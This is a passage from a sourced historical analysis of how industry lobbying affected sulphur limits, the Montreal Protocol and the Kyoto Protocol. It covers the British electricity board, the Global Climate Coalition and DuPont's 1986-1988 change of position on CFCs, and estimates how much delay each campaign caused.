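In Britain the main opponent of sulphur cuts was a state body, the Central Electricity Generating Board. It ran the power stations of England and Wales, which produced more than half of the country's sulphur dioxide. Its experts advised ministers directly, so it did not need a public campaign.

The board advised that nobody had shown that lower British emissions would bring fish back to Scandinavian lakes, and that equipment to remove sulphur would be expensive. Its scientists also argued that acid deposition might fall by much less than emissions. Sulphur dioxide needs other chemicals in the air, called oxidants, to turn into acid. If these were in short supply, some of the sulphur dioxide was not forming acid, so removing it would make little difference. This was a reasonable hypothesis, but in 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences found no strong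 evidence of such an effect across eastern North America as a whole.

Ministers had other reasons to refuse the 30% cut. British emissions had fallen by about a quarter during the 1970s, as heavy industry shrank and natural gas replaced coal and oil, but the protocol counted only cuts made after 1980. The prevailing winds also carried much of Britain's sulphur abroad, so British electricity customers would pay for benefits that went partly to Norway and Sweden. West Germany had opposed strict controls until 1982, when it changed its position after reports that its own forests were dying.

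In September 1984 the House of Commons Environment Committee recommended that Britain join the countries committed to the 30% cut. The government refused, and Britain did not sign the Helsinki Protocol in July 1985. British sulphur emissions were nevertheless more than 30% below the 1980 level by 1993, the protocol's deadline.

Ministers changed course in 1986, soon after the board accepted that its emissions were contributing to the damage, which suggests that its advice mattered a great deal. But other EC members and Norway were also pressing them, and the board's change of view made it easier to give way.

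### The US-Canada talks

The United States and Canada signed their memorandum of intent on 5 August 1980, in the last months of the Carter administration. They promised to negotiate an agreement on air pollution and set up joint groups of experts to prepare the scientific basis for it. Formal talks began in June 1981, under Reagan.

In February 1982 Canada offered to halve its eastern sulphur emissions by 1990 if the United States made a similar cut, and the American negotiators rejected the offer. When the joint scientific groups reported a year later, the Canadian members wanted to limit sulphate in rain and snow to 20 kilograms per hectare per year, to protect all but the most sensitive lakes. The American members would not endorse the limit because they said the science did not yet support a specific number.

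The Reagan administration had formed its view on the costs of sulphur controls before utilities could lobby it in office. In late 1980 David Stockman, soon to be Reagan's budget director, spoke to the National Association of Manufacturers about 170 lakes in New York that had reportedly lost their fish. He asked how much the fish were worth and whether it made sense to spend billions of dollars on controls in Ohio to save them. In 1983 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, proposed a limited programme of sulphur cuts, but Stockman opposed it and the White House did not adopt it.

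The utilities and coal companies had more influence in Congress, where members from coal states already wanted to protect miners' jobs. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, which produced high-sulphur coal, kept acid rain bills from reaching a vote while he was majority leader in 1987 and 1988.

### The Nierenberg panel

The White House also commissioned its own review of the science. Its Office of Science and Technology Policy appointed nine scientists under William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. The members included Sherwood Rowland; Gene Likens, one of the scientists who had found acid rain at Hubbard Brook; and Fred Singer, who later appeared at the GCC's press conference on climate.

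In 1983 the panel advised, contrary to the administration's policy, that the United States should begin meaningful cuts in sulphur emissions even though scientists did not fully understand acid rain. It warned that the damage might become irreversible if governments waited for definitive knowledge.

The dispute concerns the summary of the final report, which the White House released in August 1984. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, working partly from Nierenberg's papers, argue that White House staff asked for changes and that Nierenberg made them without the panel's full agreement. They say the revised summary gave more emphasis to the uncertainties and less to the risk of lasting damage. Nierenberg's defenders, including his son, have rejected the historians' wider portrait of him as a scientist who served political ends. Chairmen often edit summaries, so the main question is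 whether the other members had approved the changes.

The delay in publishing the report may have mattered more than its wording. A House subcommittee rejected an acid rain bill by one vote in May 1984, three months before the report came out. A clear recommendation from the president's own panel might have changed one vote, although the panel's 1983 advice was already public. The full report still supported cuts, but the administration did not propose any. Industry does not seem to have been behind the alleged changes. If Oreskes and Conway are right, White House officials were protecting their own policy.

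In March 1985 Reagan and the Canadian prime minister, Brian Mulroney, each appointed a special envoy on acid rain. In January 1986 the envoys recommended that the American government and industry spend $5 billion demonstrating cleaner ways to burn coal, but proposed no limits on emissions. Reagan accepted the recommendation.

The talks succeeded only after the United States had a new president and a new Senate majority leader. George Bush, who had promised action on acid rain in his 1988 campaign, proposed sulphur limits in 1989. George Mitchell, whose home state of Maine received pollution from other states, had replaced Byrd as majority leader. Congress passed the limits in 1990, so in 1991 American negotiators could offer Canada sulphur cuts that domestic law already required.

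### The Global Climate Coalition at UN meetings

In February 1991 the GCC took part in the climate convention's first negotiating session, where it argued for voluntary measures and new technology, and warned that cutting emissions could cost up to 2.4% of national income. It became a formal organisation that October because the Rio conference admitted only governments and recognised non-profit groups.

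The United States insisted that the 1992 convention contain no binding cuts. The GCC told the manufacturers' association that it had kept up "a strong and effective presence". In 1993 it also claimed a "pivotal role" in keeping the Clinton administration's climate plan voluntary. These claims are weak evidence of influence, because the GCC was reporting to the association that had founded it and had reason to take credit. The first Bush administration had its own reasons for opposing binding limits, as Stockman had for opposing sulphur cuts.

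The GCC sent 25 delegates to the first conference of the convention's member states, in Berlin in 1995, but failed to stop governments from agreeing to negotiate numerical limits on emissions. The limits would apply only to developed countries, and the exemption for developing countries later gave the GCC its most effective argument.

The Climate Investigations Center counted 45 people with ties to the GCC at the second conference, in Geneva in July 1996. Twenty-eight of them registered as GCC representatives. The other 17 worked for member companies, including Dow Chemical, BP and Duke Power, but attended under the names of eight other organisations. Three members of the GCC's science committee attended, but none registered with the GCC. After the conference, representatives who had registered under different organisations met to compare notes and draft language for the IPCC.

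The center describes this as one coordinated coalition under many names. Registering with a different group was not necessarily deceptive, because companies belonged to several associations and a carmaker's employee could reasonably attend with the car industry's association. But a delegate who met people from an industry federation and from the GCC could have thought they were independent of each other when they were working together. This concern applies most clearly to the science committee's members, who were working on the GCC's own positions.

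The GCC also paid to follow the IPCC's work through its "IPCC Tracker" budget, which covered reports on the IPCC's findings and company scientists' travel to its meetings. The budget exceeded $78,000 in 1996. The center describes it in one place as two and a half times larger than any other item, and in another as two and a half times the average committee's funds. The center also puts the budget at 30% of all committee spending, which would make the total about $260,000.

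Businesses are allowed to attend IPCC meetings and comment on drafts, and $78,000 is not much for a year's work. The center's evidence of bad faith concerns how the GCC used this access, emphasising findings that helped its members and leaving out those that did not. A draft memo from its science committee has a handwritten suggestion that the IPCC delete a passage about the inequity of climate change for vulnerable regions. The center also reports that an IPCC technical paper adopted some of the GCC's wording, though reviewers of all kinds influence how such papers are worded.

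In 1996 and 1997 the GCC met members of Congress and senior officials, including President Clinton, at least ten times. It told the State Department that there was no need to rush into controls. The department was not persuaded, as the American delegation showed by supporting binding targets at Geneva.

### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

The GCC then concentrated on the Senate, which could still block ratification. In 1995, its publicity firm had suggested that the GCC target key members of Congress and recruit business leaders in their districts to make its case. William O'Keefe, a leader of the GCC, later said the group met members of Congress every week. It also worked with Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska, to gather support for conditions on any climate treaty.

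On 25 July 1997 the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. The senators declared that the United States should not sign a treaty that limited developed countries' emissions unless it also set limits for developing countries over the same period, or any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was not binding, so President Clinton could still sign a treaty that met neither condition. But 34 senators are enough to block ratification, and all 95 who voted had supported the conditions.

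The first condition conflicted with what governments had agreed, with American support, in Berlin two years earlier. The American negotiators could not meet it without reopening that agreement, and developing countries would not accept reopening it. The GCC had raised the same objection in 1990, and the Senate had now made it the test for ratification.

It is hard to tell how many votes the GCC changed. Byrd represented a coal state and had blocked acid rain bills for years, so he did not need persuading. Some senators who favoured a climate treaty, including John Kerry, also voted for the resolution, which they thought would allow developing countries to accept different limits from rich ones. The Climate Investigations Center cites $63 million in contributions to members of Congress on behalf of GCC members between 1989 and 1999. Those companies also had interests in taxes, trade and many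 other subjects, so the total is a poor measure of what they spent to influence climate votes.

The $13 million Global Climate Information Project began two months after the unanimous vote, so it cannot explain that result. Its slogan was "It's not global and it won't work," and its advertisements warned of higher petrol prices. O'Keefe considered the campaign very successful in turning the public against the treaty, but he had helped to run it.

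In 1998 the project and the GCC tried to raise money for another campaign and failed. Most members thought the resolution and the Republican majority in the Senate had already made ratification impossible, and a GCC official told Brulle that "the appetite just wasn't there". That November, the Clinton administration tried to satisfy the Senate by persuading developing countries to join an emissions trading system, but failed at the Buenos Aires conference.

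### The 2001 talking points

On 13 March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to Hagel and three other senators that he opposed the Kyoto Protocol. He cited the 95–0 vote and objected that the protocol exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. These were the two objections in the Senate's resolution, and the GCC had been making both since 1990.

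Three months later, on 21 June, officials met representatives of the GCC. The government's talking points for the meeting included the line that the president had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you". The Climate Investigations Center obtained the document and identifies it as a State Department briefing for Paula Dobriansky, an under secretary. Brulle, however, describes the meeting as one with White House staff.

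The line is the most direct evidence that the GCC influenced a president's decision on the treaty, but officials write talking points partly to please their visitors. Bush had also opposed the protocol during his 2000 election campaign, so the GCC may only have confirmed a view he already held. In the same letter to the senators, however, he abandoned a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, after weeks of lobbying by opponents that included coal and electricity companies.

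## How much delay the campaigns caused, and by which tactics

The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. Europe's sulphur limits came about 17 years after the Swedish scientist Svante Odén's warnings in 1967 and 1968, and the Kyoto Protocol came nine years after Hansen's testimony in 1988. These gaps are a poor measure of the campaigns' effect. Kyoto's is the shortest, which would make the Global Climate Coalition (GCC) look the least effective of the three campaigns, but the United States never ratified the treaty the GCC opposed. The gaps also depend on the starting point. Counting from the 1974 article in *Science* shortens the sulphur gap to 11 years, and counting from the warnings American utilities had received by 1968 lengthens Kyoto's to 29.

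Measuring the delay a campaign caused means estimating when governments would have acted without it. The analyst has to decide which pressures on governments to remove, because some would have existed without the campaign. DuPont would still have told officials what a ban would cost if it had run no advertisements, and senators from coal states would still have had miners to protect if coal companies had sent no mailings.

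Two kinds of evidence help to test claims about what would have happened without a campaign. One is the order of decisions. If officials had settled on a policy before the campaign reached them, the campaign did not cause that choice, though it may have stopped them from changing their minds. The other is comparison with countries that had the same science but a weaker campaign. These comparisons can mislead, because countries with weak campaigns usually also had less at stake.

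A campaign often changes only the odds of a decision. Suppose a legislature votes on a bill every two years and has a 50% chance of passing it each time. The average wait is 2 ÷ 0.5, or four years. If a campaign lowers the chance to 40%, the average wait rises to five years, a delay of one year. Historians could not identify this delay from archives, because any single vote might have gone the same way without the campaign.

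### CFCs

The delay is easiest to date for the American ban on CFCs in aerosol sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe note that Oregon banned them in 1975, three years before the federal government. The academy's review and the writing of the rules took up most of those three years. If the federal task force had asked agencies to start drafting in June 1975, they would have begun 16 months earlier. The campaign can't have caused much more delay than that, and may have caused less, since it was reasonable to wait for the academy even without DuPont's request.

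The next possible delay began in 1980, when the EPA published its plan to control other uses of CFCs and then let it lapse. Of the rival explanations, the Reagan administration's dislike of new regulation fits the dates better than the academy's lower estimates of ozone loss. Reagan took office in January 1981, and the academy published those estimates in 1982 and 1983, too late to explain why the plan first stalled. They do help to explain why nobody revived it. Roger Pielke Jr., in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, writes that some members of Congress seized on the 1982 report to argue against regulation.

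The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy probably added little to the delay. In 1983, Canada and the Nordic countries, which wanted a treaty, proposed only a worldwide ban on non-essential sprays. Even without a lobby, an American administration opposed to regulation was unlikely to limit CFCs in refrigeration or foams when the governments most worried about ozone were not yet asking for such limits.

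The European producers bear more responsibility for delay. If the European Community had accepted the Toronto Group's proposals at Vienna in March 1985, governments could have signed a protocol 30 months before Montreal. The evidence of company influence is also better in this case, and includes the official instruction on Atochem's letterhead. But the French state controlled Atochem's parent company, and the British government defended its own producer, so both governments might have resisted even without the companies' influence. The producers' influence at Vienna could therefore have delayed a protocol by at most 30 months.

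An earlier protocol might also have been weaker. The Toronto Group's options dealt mainly with sprays, and governments that had just signed a treaty might have waited years to reopen it. In 1987, after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone loss had made the threat more urgent, governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs for all purposes. The producers could not have foreseen this when they resisted controls in 1985, but it makes the net effect of the delay harder to judge.

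### What each lost year cost the ozone layer

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021), Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues modelled a world in which governments began to replace CFCs in 1975. They divided production records by use and cut each use by as much as they thought existing technology allowed. In the model, CFCs fell by 97% in sprays and by half in closed-cell insulating foam, and better servicing saved a quarter of what remained.

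The researchers then calculated how quickly the gases would escape. Spray cans release them within a year, but refrigerators and foam leak them for decades. They used these emissions to work out how much chlorine and bromine would reach the stratosphere, weighting each by how strongly it destroys ozone. They counted the ozone layer as recovered once this total returned to its 1980 level.

In the model, early action lowered peak ozone loss by about 20% over the middle latitudes and 30% over the poles. The global ozone layer recovered about 20 years sooner and the Antarctic hole about 25 years sooner. The hole still formed, because the CFCs already released were enough to create it, but it was smaller and shallower. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and early action in the model avoided emissions equivalent to 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1975 and 2000, about 16% of the carbon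 dioxide the world emitted in those years.

Dividing the 20 to 25 years of postponed recovery by the 12 years between possible action in 1975 and the Montreal Protocol suggests that each year of waiting postponed recovery by about 1.7 to 2.1 years. The effect is longer than the wait because each year of high production adds CFCs that last for decades. At the lower rate, the 30 months lost at Vienna would have postponed recovery by about four years. The real effect was probably smaller, since sprays made up only about a third of reported sales by 1983.

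Willi and colleagues call their assumptions conservative, but several look optimistic. Companies announced some of the substitutes only in 1988 and 1989, after the protocol had given them a reason to look. After one year of research, Bell Laboratories and AT&T did develop a replacement for half of the CFC-113 they used as a solvent, which supports the idea that governments could have prompted the same work earlier. The model also assumes that the whole world gave up most CFC sprays in a single year, and that developing countries moved as fast as rich ones.

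Willi and colleagues, one of whom had worked on ozone for DuPont, also do not blame industry for the 12 years. They write that the science was still uncertain in 1974, that nobody had credibly estimated the costs and benefits, and that the path governments took was not unreasonable.

In one simulation of a world with no controls, described by NASA Earth Observatory, ozone over the tropics collapses to near zero within six years in the 2050s. The summer ultraviolet index at middle latitudes eventually reaches 30, three times the level now considered extreme. Willi and colleagues report an EPA estimate that the Montreal Protocol will prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer and about 1.6 million deaths from it in the United States. These figures show the value of having a treaty, but dividing them by a number of years would not give the harm caused by a year's delay, because much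 of the damage in a world without controls comes from decades of further growth in emissions.

### Acid rain

American utilities and coal companies were still campaigning against the sulphur limits when Congress passed them in 1990. By then Bush had replaced Reagan, and George Mitchell had replaced Robert Byrd as Senate majority leader. Since the limits passed after these two changes even though the campaign continued, the campaign was probably not the main obstacle.

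The strongest case that a campaign caused delay is the House subcommittee vote of May 1984, which the acid rain bill's supporters lost by one. Even if the campaign changed that vote, the bill would still have needed to pass the full committee, the House and the Senate, and then get past Reagan. With an even chance at each of those four stages, it would have had about a 6% chance of becoming law. A 1984 law would have come six years earlier than the actual one, so the campaign's average delay would be about four months. With a 70% chance at each stage, the average delay would be about 17 months. Reagan's opposition makes the lower figure more realistic.

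Coal-state politics was partly connected to the campaign, because the coal companies that paid for the mailings also employed voters in those states. But Byrd would have had reason to protect high-sulphur coal even without the mailings.

Whether a country received or exported pollution explains the positions of several governments better than the strength of their lobbies does. Norway and Sweden, where much of the sulphur came from abroad, pressed for the 30% cut. Britain and the United States, which exported sulphur to their neighbours, both refused to sign the Helsinki Protocol, although Britain had no public campaign comparable to the American one. West Germany changed sides after reports that its own forests were dying, though controls would still have cost its power stations money.

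In Britain, the electricity board's private advice probably caused some delay. The government changed its policy two years after the parliamentary committee advised it to join the 30% group, so two years is a fair upper estimate, although foreign pressure was growing over the same period. Britain met the 30% target by 1993 without having signed the protocol, so its refusal affected diplomacy more than emissions.

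### Climate

The GCC did not noticeably delay the Kyoto Protocol. Governments agreed in Berlin in 1995 to negotiate limits and adopted them in December 1997. According to Brulle, the GCC considered the Berlin decision a disaster. Its campaign may have had more effect on the 1992 convention, which contained no binding cuts, and on whether the United States ratified Kyoto.

If the GCC was responsible for keeping limits out of the convention, it delayed them by about five years. The evidence that it was responsible is weak, because it comes mainly from the GCC's own claims.

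The Senate might have rejected Kyoto even without the GCC's campaign. Ratification required 67 votes if all 100 senators were present. Ninety-five had voted for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, whose conditions Kyoto did not meet, and the other five had not voted. Even with the support of all five, the treaty would have needed 62 of the 95. Some, like John Kerry, might have voted for it despite the resolution. But the GCC's campaign blocked ratification only if it turned dozens of senators against a treaty they would otherwise have supported. Senators also had other reasons to oppose it, since some represented states that mined coal or made cars, and many disliked exempting China.

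The European Union and Japan ratified the protocol in 2002, and it entered into force without the United States in 2005. This could mean that the American campaign was decisive, but the political systems also differed. A European government with a parliamentary majority can usually ratify a treaty without the opposition's votes.

Brulle writes that the Lewinsky scandal had also drained the Clinton administration's political capital by the time it might have submitted the protocol. By 1998 most GCC members thought ratification so unlikely that they would not pay for another campaign, although the GCC had helped bring about the resolution that reassured them.

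The GCC's publicity firm, E. Bruce Harrison, made larger claims in undated promotional material. It said that the coalition had "successfully turned the tide on press coverage" of climate science and had influenced the Clinton administration's choice of voluntary measures in 1993. The firm had an obvious commercial reason to say this. Brulle repeats the claim in discussing the GCC's impact, and adds that no government action to limit American carbon emissions succeeded while the GCC existed. That is true, but Congress also passed no national cap in the decade after the GCC disbanded. Later coalitions may have continued its work, as Brulle argues, or the obstacles may have been larger than any one lobby.

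Recent research has catalogued the opposition to climate policy in more detail. *Climate Obstruction* (edited by Timmons Roberts, Milani and colleagues, 2025), a global assessment, defines obstruction as intentional efforts to slow or block policies in line with the scientific consensus. These efforts count whether or not they succeed, so a long list of them doesn't establish how much delay they caused.

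The Climate Social Science Network's *Sabotaging Climate Action Around The World*, which promotes the book, goes further and claims that industry has sabotaged climate policy and that climate advocacy has not failed. The network, which also funded Brulle's study, points out that as many as 89% of people want more climate action from their leaders. But someone can want more action and still oppose a particular law that raises the price of petrol.

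De Pryck's chapter of the book, *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2025), describes awards that the Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, has given to governments since the 1990s for "doing the most to achieve the least". Some of these governments have their own reasons for resisting limits. Another chapter, *How Coal, Utilities, and Transportation Impede Climate Action* (2025), finds important differences between industries and regions. Comparing those differences with when each country adopted limits could help to separate the effect of lobbying from that of national interest.

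### Estimates of what lobbying achieves

The economists Meng and Rode (2019) tried to measure the effect of lobbying directly in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*. They studied the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. The House passed it in 2009, but it failed in the Senate the next year. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago.

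Meng and Rode first estimated which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill. They compared movements in share prices with the bill's perceived chance of passing, which they took from a prediction market where people bet on whether it would pass. For example, if the chance of passage rose by 10 percentage points and a company's shares fell by 1% as a result, investors expected the bill to cut the company's value by about 10%.

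They compared these expected gains and losses with lobbying records and found that lobbying by companies that stood to lose was more effective than lobbying by those that stood to gain. They put this into a model in which each company spends money to raise or lower the bill's chances. On balance, lobbying lowered the probability of passage by 13 percentage points, from 55% to 42%, according to UC Santa Barbara. Earlier research had put the global cost of the bill's failure at $467 billion, and 13% of that is about $60 billion (Gabbatiss, 2019, *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*).

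The estimate relies on a share-price method that works only for listed companies, and on lobbying records that leave out advertising and payments to think tanks. Meng and Rode did not observe any senator changing a vote. They inferred influence partly from how much companies chose to spend, so the estimate may be too high if executives overrated lobbying. The opposition was also varied. Gabbatiss lists Boeing, Walmart and Ford among the expected losers, and General Electric among the big spenders that stood to gain.

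The earlier formula converts a change in probability into delay. If Congress had considered the same bill every two years, the average wait would have been 3.6 years at a 55% chance and 4.8 years at 42%, a delay of a little over a year. But by 2019 Congress had not come as close to passing such a bill again. When opportunities are so rare, losing one can delay a law by far more than a year.

Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, found a much smaller effect. She tracked 538 energy policies through Congress in 2007 and 2008 as legislators moved them between bills. In her model, lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of 0.05 percentage points, and one group acting alone would have to spend at least $3 million to change it by 1.2 points. Lobbying still made financial sense because the average policy was worth more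 than $500 million to a group. A 1.2-point change in the chance of gaining $500 million is worth $6 million, twice that minimum spending.

The two findings are compatible. Over 70% of the policies in Kang's sample never reached the floor of either chamber, and lobbying could do little to change the outcome for most of them. Waxman-Markey was close to passing and attracted more lobbying money than any other policy between 2000 and 2016. Money seems to matter most when the outcome is in doubt. Neither study covers a treaty or a campaign to dispute science, so neither can show how many years of delay the GCC caused.

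### Ranking the tactics

| Tactic, from strongest to weakest evidence of delay | Best case | Likely upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing governments' positions | European CFC producers before the Vienna conference | 30 months |
| Paying for research and asking governments to wait | US aerosol rules, 1975–76 | 16 months |
| Forecasting high costs | US Senate's conditions on Kyoto, 1997 | Unknown |
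| Disputing findings and attacking scientists | No treaty decision that it clearly changed | Unknown, probably short |

Companies had the most effect when they could advise the officials who set a government's position or draft text for them. The Community's instruction on Atochem's letterhead and the British electricity board's advice each link a company to a decision. Meng and Rode's study also suggests that lobbying can change the chance that a measure passes in a close vote.

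The effect of requests to wait can also be traced, because governments said they were waiting. The length of the delay depended on whether officials had set a date. In 1976 the academy allowed no more than two years, and the aerosol ban followed. The Reagan administration set no date for accepting sulphur limits, and the ten-year research programme gave it a reason to postpone them throughout the decade. It would probably have opposed the limits even without the programme, so the length of the acid rain delay probably overstates the effect of requests to wait.

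The effect of cost forecasts is harder to judge. One of the Senate's two tests for a climate treaty was whether it would seriously harm the American economy, and the GCC had been paying for forecasts of such harm since 1989. But the government had also published high estimates, and a senator from a coal state could have seen the risk to mining jobs without the industry's forecasts.

Of all the tactics, attacks on scientists produced the most hostile publicity, but there is the least evidence that they caused delay. Johnson Wax gave up CFC sprays in the same month that DuPont advertised its doubts about the evidence against CFCs. Within weeks of the attack on Ben Santer, governments met and endorsed the IPCC's assessment, and the United States moved towards binding targets. A year later the Senate set two conditions for a climate treaty, and neither concerned the science.

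This tactic may still have had effects that can't be measured from treaty dates. Under pressure, the EPA left Rowland out of some meetings, and nobody knows what he would have persuaded it to do. Public doubt also builds up slowly and can become useful years later. When President Bush dropped his promise to limit carbon dioxide from power plants in March 2001, he cited incomplete scientific knowledge about the causes of climate change.

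## Why DuPont changed sides between 1986 and 1988

DuPont changed its policy on CFCs twice in 18 months. In September 1986 it asked governments to adopt an international limit, although it still opposed deep cuts. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making the main CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply and had helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, so its change of position weakened the industry's opposition.

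DuPont said it had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, argue that the company was pursuing its economic interests, helped by the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. The business school INSEAD asks students in its case study *DuPont's Choice* (2026) why the company did not act in the 1970s and whether it should have behaved differently.

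### The lawsuit and the ozone hole

When British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone loss in May 1985, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) had already sued the EPA over its shelved 1980 notice. The notice had called CFC emissions a significant and increasing threat to health and the environment, and the NRDC argued that this conclusion legally required the EPA to regulate. The EPA replied that newer research had superseded the science in the notice. The Alliance asked to join the case as a defendant so that it could take part in the settlement talks, and the court agreed in March 1985.

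The court approved a settlement on 17 May 1986. The EPA had to propose new rules, or explain why none were needed, by May 1987, and make a final decision by November 1987. Later changes moved the final deadline to August 1988. Colson (1987), in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions*, and his State Department colleague Deborah Kennedy explained to their superiors that the order required the EPA to make a decision but did not require it to regulate. The Alliance stayed neutral on the terms, and Kennedy suspected this was because it did not want to concede that the timetable allowed enough time for a reasonable decision.

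Scientists still disagreed about whether chlorine or a natural process had caused the Antarctic ozone loss, but the image of a hole in the sky drew more public attention than a gradual global decline had. In the spring of 1986 environmental groups called for immediate cuts, and the NRDC's David Doniger warned of an emergency that would make the Chernobyl nuclear accident "look like a trash fire at the county dump". EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere.

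The figure was so high because CFCs break down slowly. If a CFC lasts 75 years on average, about one seventy-fifth of the amount in the air breaks down each year. If the air holds 12 years' worth of emissions at the current rate, the amount that breaks down each year equals 12 ÷ 75, or 16%, of a year's emissions. Companies would then have to cut emissions by 84% to stop the total from rising.

### The internal review and the 1986 statement

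In June 1986, a month after the court order, two scientists at DuPont began reviewing the evidence. Joe Steed was the environmental manager of the Freon division, which made the company's CFCs. Mack McFarland was an atmospheric scientist hired in the early 1980s. They used models and assumptions similar to those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization, and accounted for rising production. Demand for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the sales lost when the United States banned CFC sprays, and DuPont expected growth of several percent a year to continue indefinitely.

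Steed and McFarland found that this growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. Because Steed helped to make both the scientific and political cases, it is difficult to tell which persuaded the company.

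DuPont announced its change of policy in September 1986, after waiting for the Alliance to support international limits. Falkner writes that DuPont single-handedly destroyed the industry's united front. That describes its break with the European producers better than it describes events in the United States, where DuPont had worked through the Alliance to win over the companies that used CFCs.

Joseph Glas, the director of the Freon division, sent out the new position with a letter dated 26 September. DuPont still saw "no immediate hazard to health or the environment" in the amount of CFCs then being released, but concluded that it would now be "prudent to limit world-wide emissions" while research continued. It supported a protocol to the Vienna Convention and asked that any further American rules be consistent with international agreements.

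DuPont said it had earlier supported waiting because scientists had seemed likely to answer the main questions fairly soon and worldwide CFC production was not growing. By 1986 production had returned to its mid-1970s level, and DuPont thought the remaining questions could take decades to settle. It now used scientific uncertainty as a reason to adopt limits rather than postpone them.

DuPont's proposed limit was much weaker than the cut EPA officials had in mind. If companies held emissions steady, CFCs would still accumulate because, on the assumptions above, about six times as much would enter the air each year as broke down. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted to phase out the chemicals within ten. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* quotes the company as telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".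 DuPont accepted the Montreal Protocol's 50% cut partly because it feared stricter American rules, and only after US officials had assured it that the treaty would not favour European producers.

### From refusal to phase-out

In the autumn of 1987, soon after governments signed the protocol, research aircraft over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone. This was strong evidence that chlorine was causing the ozone hole. A scientific conference confirmed the findings in November, according to NJIT, but DuPont did not change its policy.

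On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused the three senators' request to honour the 1975 pledge. He wrote that there was "no available measure of the contribution of CFCs to any observed ozone change". This was hard to reconcile with the Antarctic measurements, although scientists had not yet published an estimate of how much CFCs had reduced global ozone.

Eleven days later, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists assembled by NASA, reported that ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3% over much of the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. These measurements met the condition that the industry's own research panel had set in 1981, when it argued that regulators could wait until instruments showed a significant loss.

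McFarland, a DuPont scientist, was the only member of the Ozone Trends Panel from industry, and he had been working on its report when Heckert denied that dramatic cuts were necessary. It is unclear what he could tell DuPont before publication. Once the report was public, he and Steed recommended that the company end nearly all CFC production. Senior managers agreed within about a week, and Heckert told the senators on 24 March that DuPont would work towards a total phase-out.

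DuPont had calculated that, under the Montreal Protocol, the rate of ozone destruction would more than double over the next century, even if governments made the cuts in five years instead of ten (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*). Heckert's letter set no date for ending production. Later that year, *Du Pont's position on CFCs* (Glas) gave the turn of the century as the target. In 1991 the company brought the date forward to 1996 after UN agencies found that ozone was disappearing faster than expected (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

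### How much new science explains

The science explains the timing of the second decision well. DuPont refused to act on 4 March, the panel then published its report, and DuPont announced the phase-out on 24 March. Dwight Bedsole, a DuPont manager, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision.

A Harvard Business School case study describes March 1988 as the critical turning point, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had already committed to substitutes in 1986 and only accelerated the change in 1988. DuPont's managers also knew that the panel's findings would lead governments to tighten the timetable. Bedsole's account fits this argument, because managers who had already worked out the commercial case would not have needed to discuss it that week.

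Scientific evidence explains the 1986 decision less well. DuPont announced its new position sixteen months after British scientists reported the ozone loss over Antarctica, but did not mention that loss. It instead cited measurements that showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years. When the journal *Environmental Conservation* reprinted the text, its editor added a footnote directing readers to a comment by Sherwood Rowland and a statement by the American expedition to Antarctica.

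A DuPont spokesman seems to have given a different explanation. In *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (December 1986), Montague reported that, according to the spokesman, the company had responded to new findings about CFCs and to the 40% fall in ozone over the South Pole. Montague was writing a campaign newsletter and did not quote the spokesman directly, so some of the wording may be Montague's. If the report is accurate, the Antarctic loss influenced DuPont more than its formal statement suggests.

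DuPont's argument about growth was sound but not new. The company wrote that models predicted significant ozone loss if emissions rose to between three and five times their current level. At 3% growth a year, emissions would triple in about 37 years and reach five times the current level in about 54. At 5%, it would take about 23 and 33 years. The European Commission had warned in January 1985 that other uses would offset any cut in sprays, and DuPont already had the industry's production figures. But total production had stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983, so the growth that undermined the company's old position had only recently become obvious.

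### The threat of stricter American rules

The threat of regulation fits the events of 1986 better. DuPont began its review within weeks of the court order, and when it changed its position, it asked specifically for American rules that matched the treaty. It also had reason to fear another national ban, because the 1978 ban on sprays had left American producers with too much capacity and unable to raise prices.

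It is less certain how strict the new rules would have been. A court could overturn the EPA's decision only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that the agency had ignored relevant factors or had not reasonably connected its decision to the facts. This test favours the agency, but the EPA had said on the record that continued CFC use carried a large risk, and Colson agreed in a June 1987 memo that a decision to take no action would probably not survive a challenge. He wrote the memo nine months after DuPont's announcement, so it cannot have influenced the announcement. The Alliance, however, had been a party to the case since 1985 and knew that the EPA faced a deadline.

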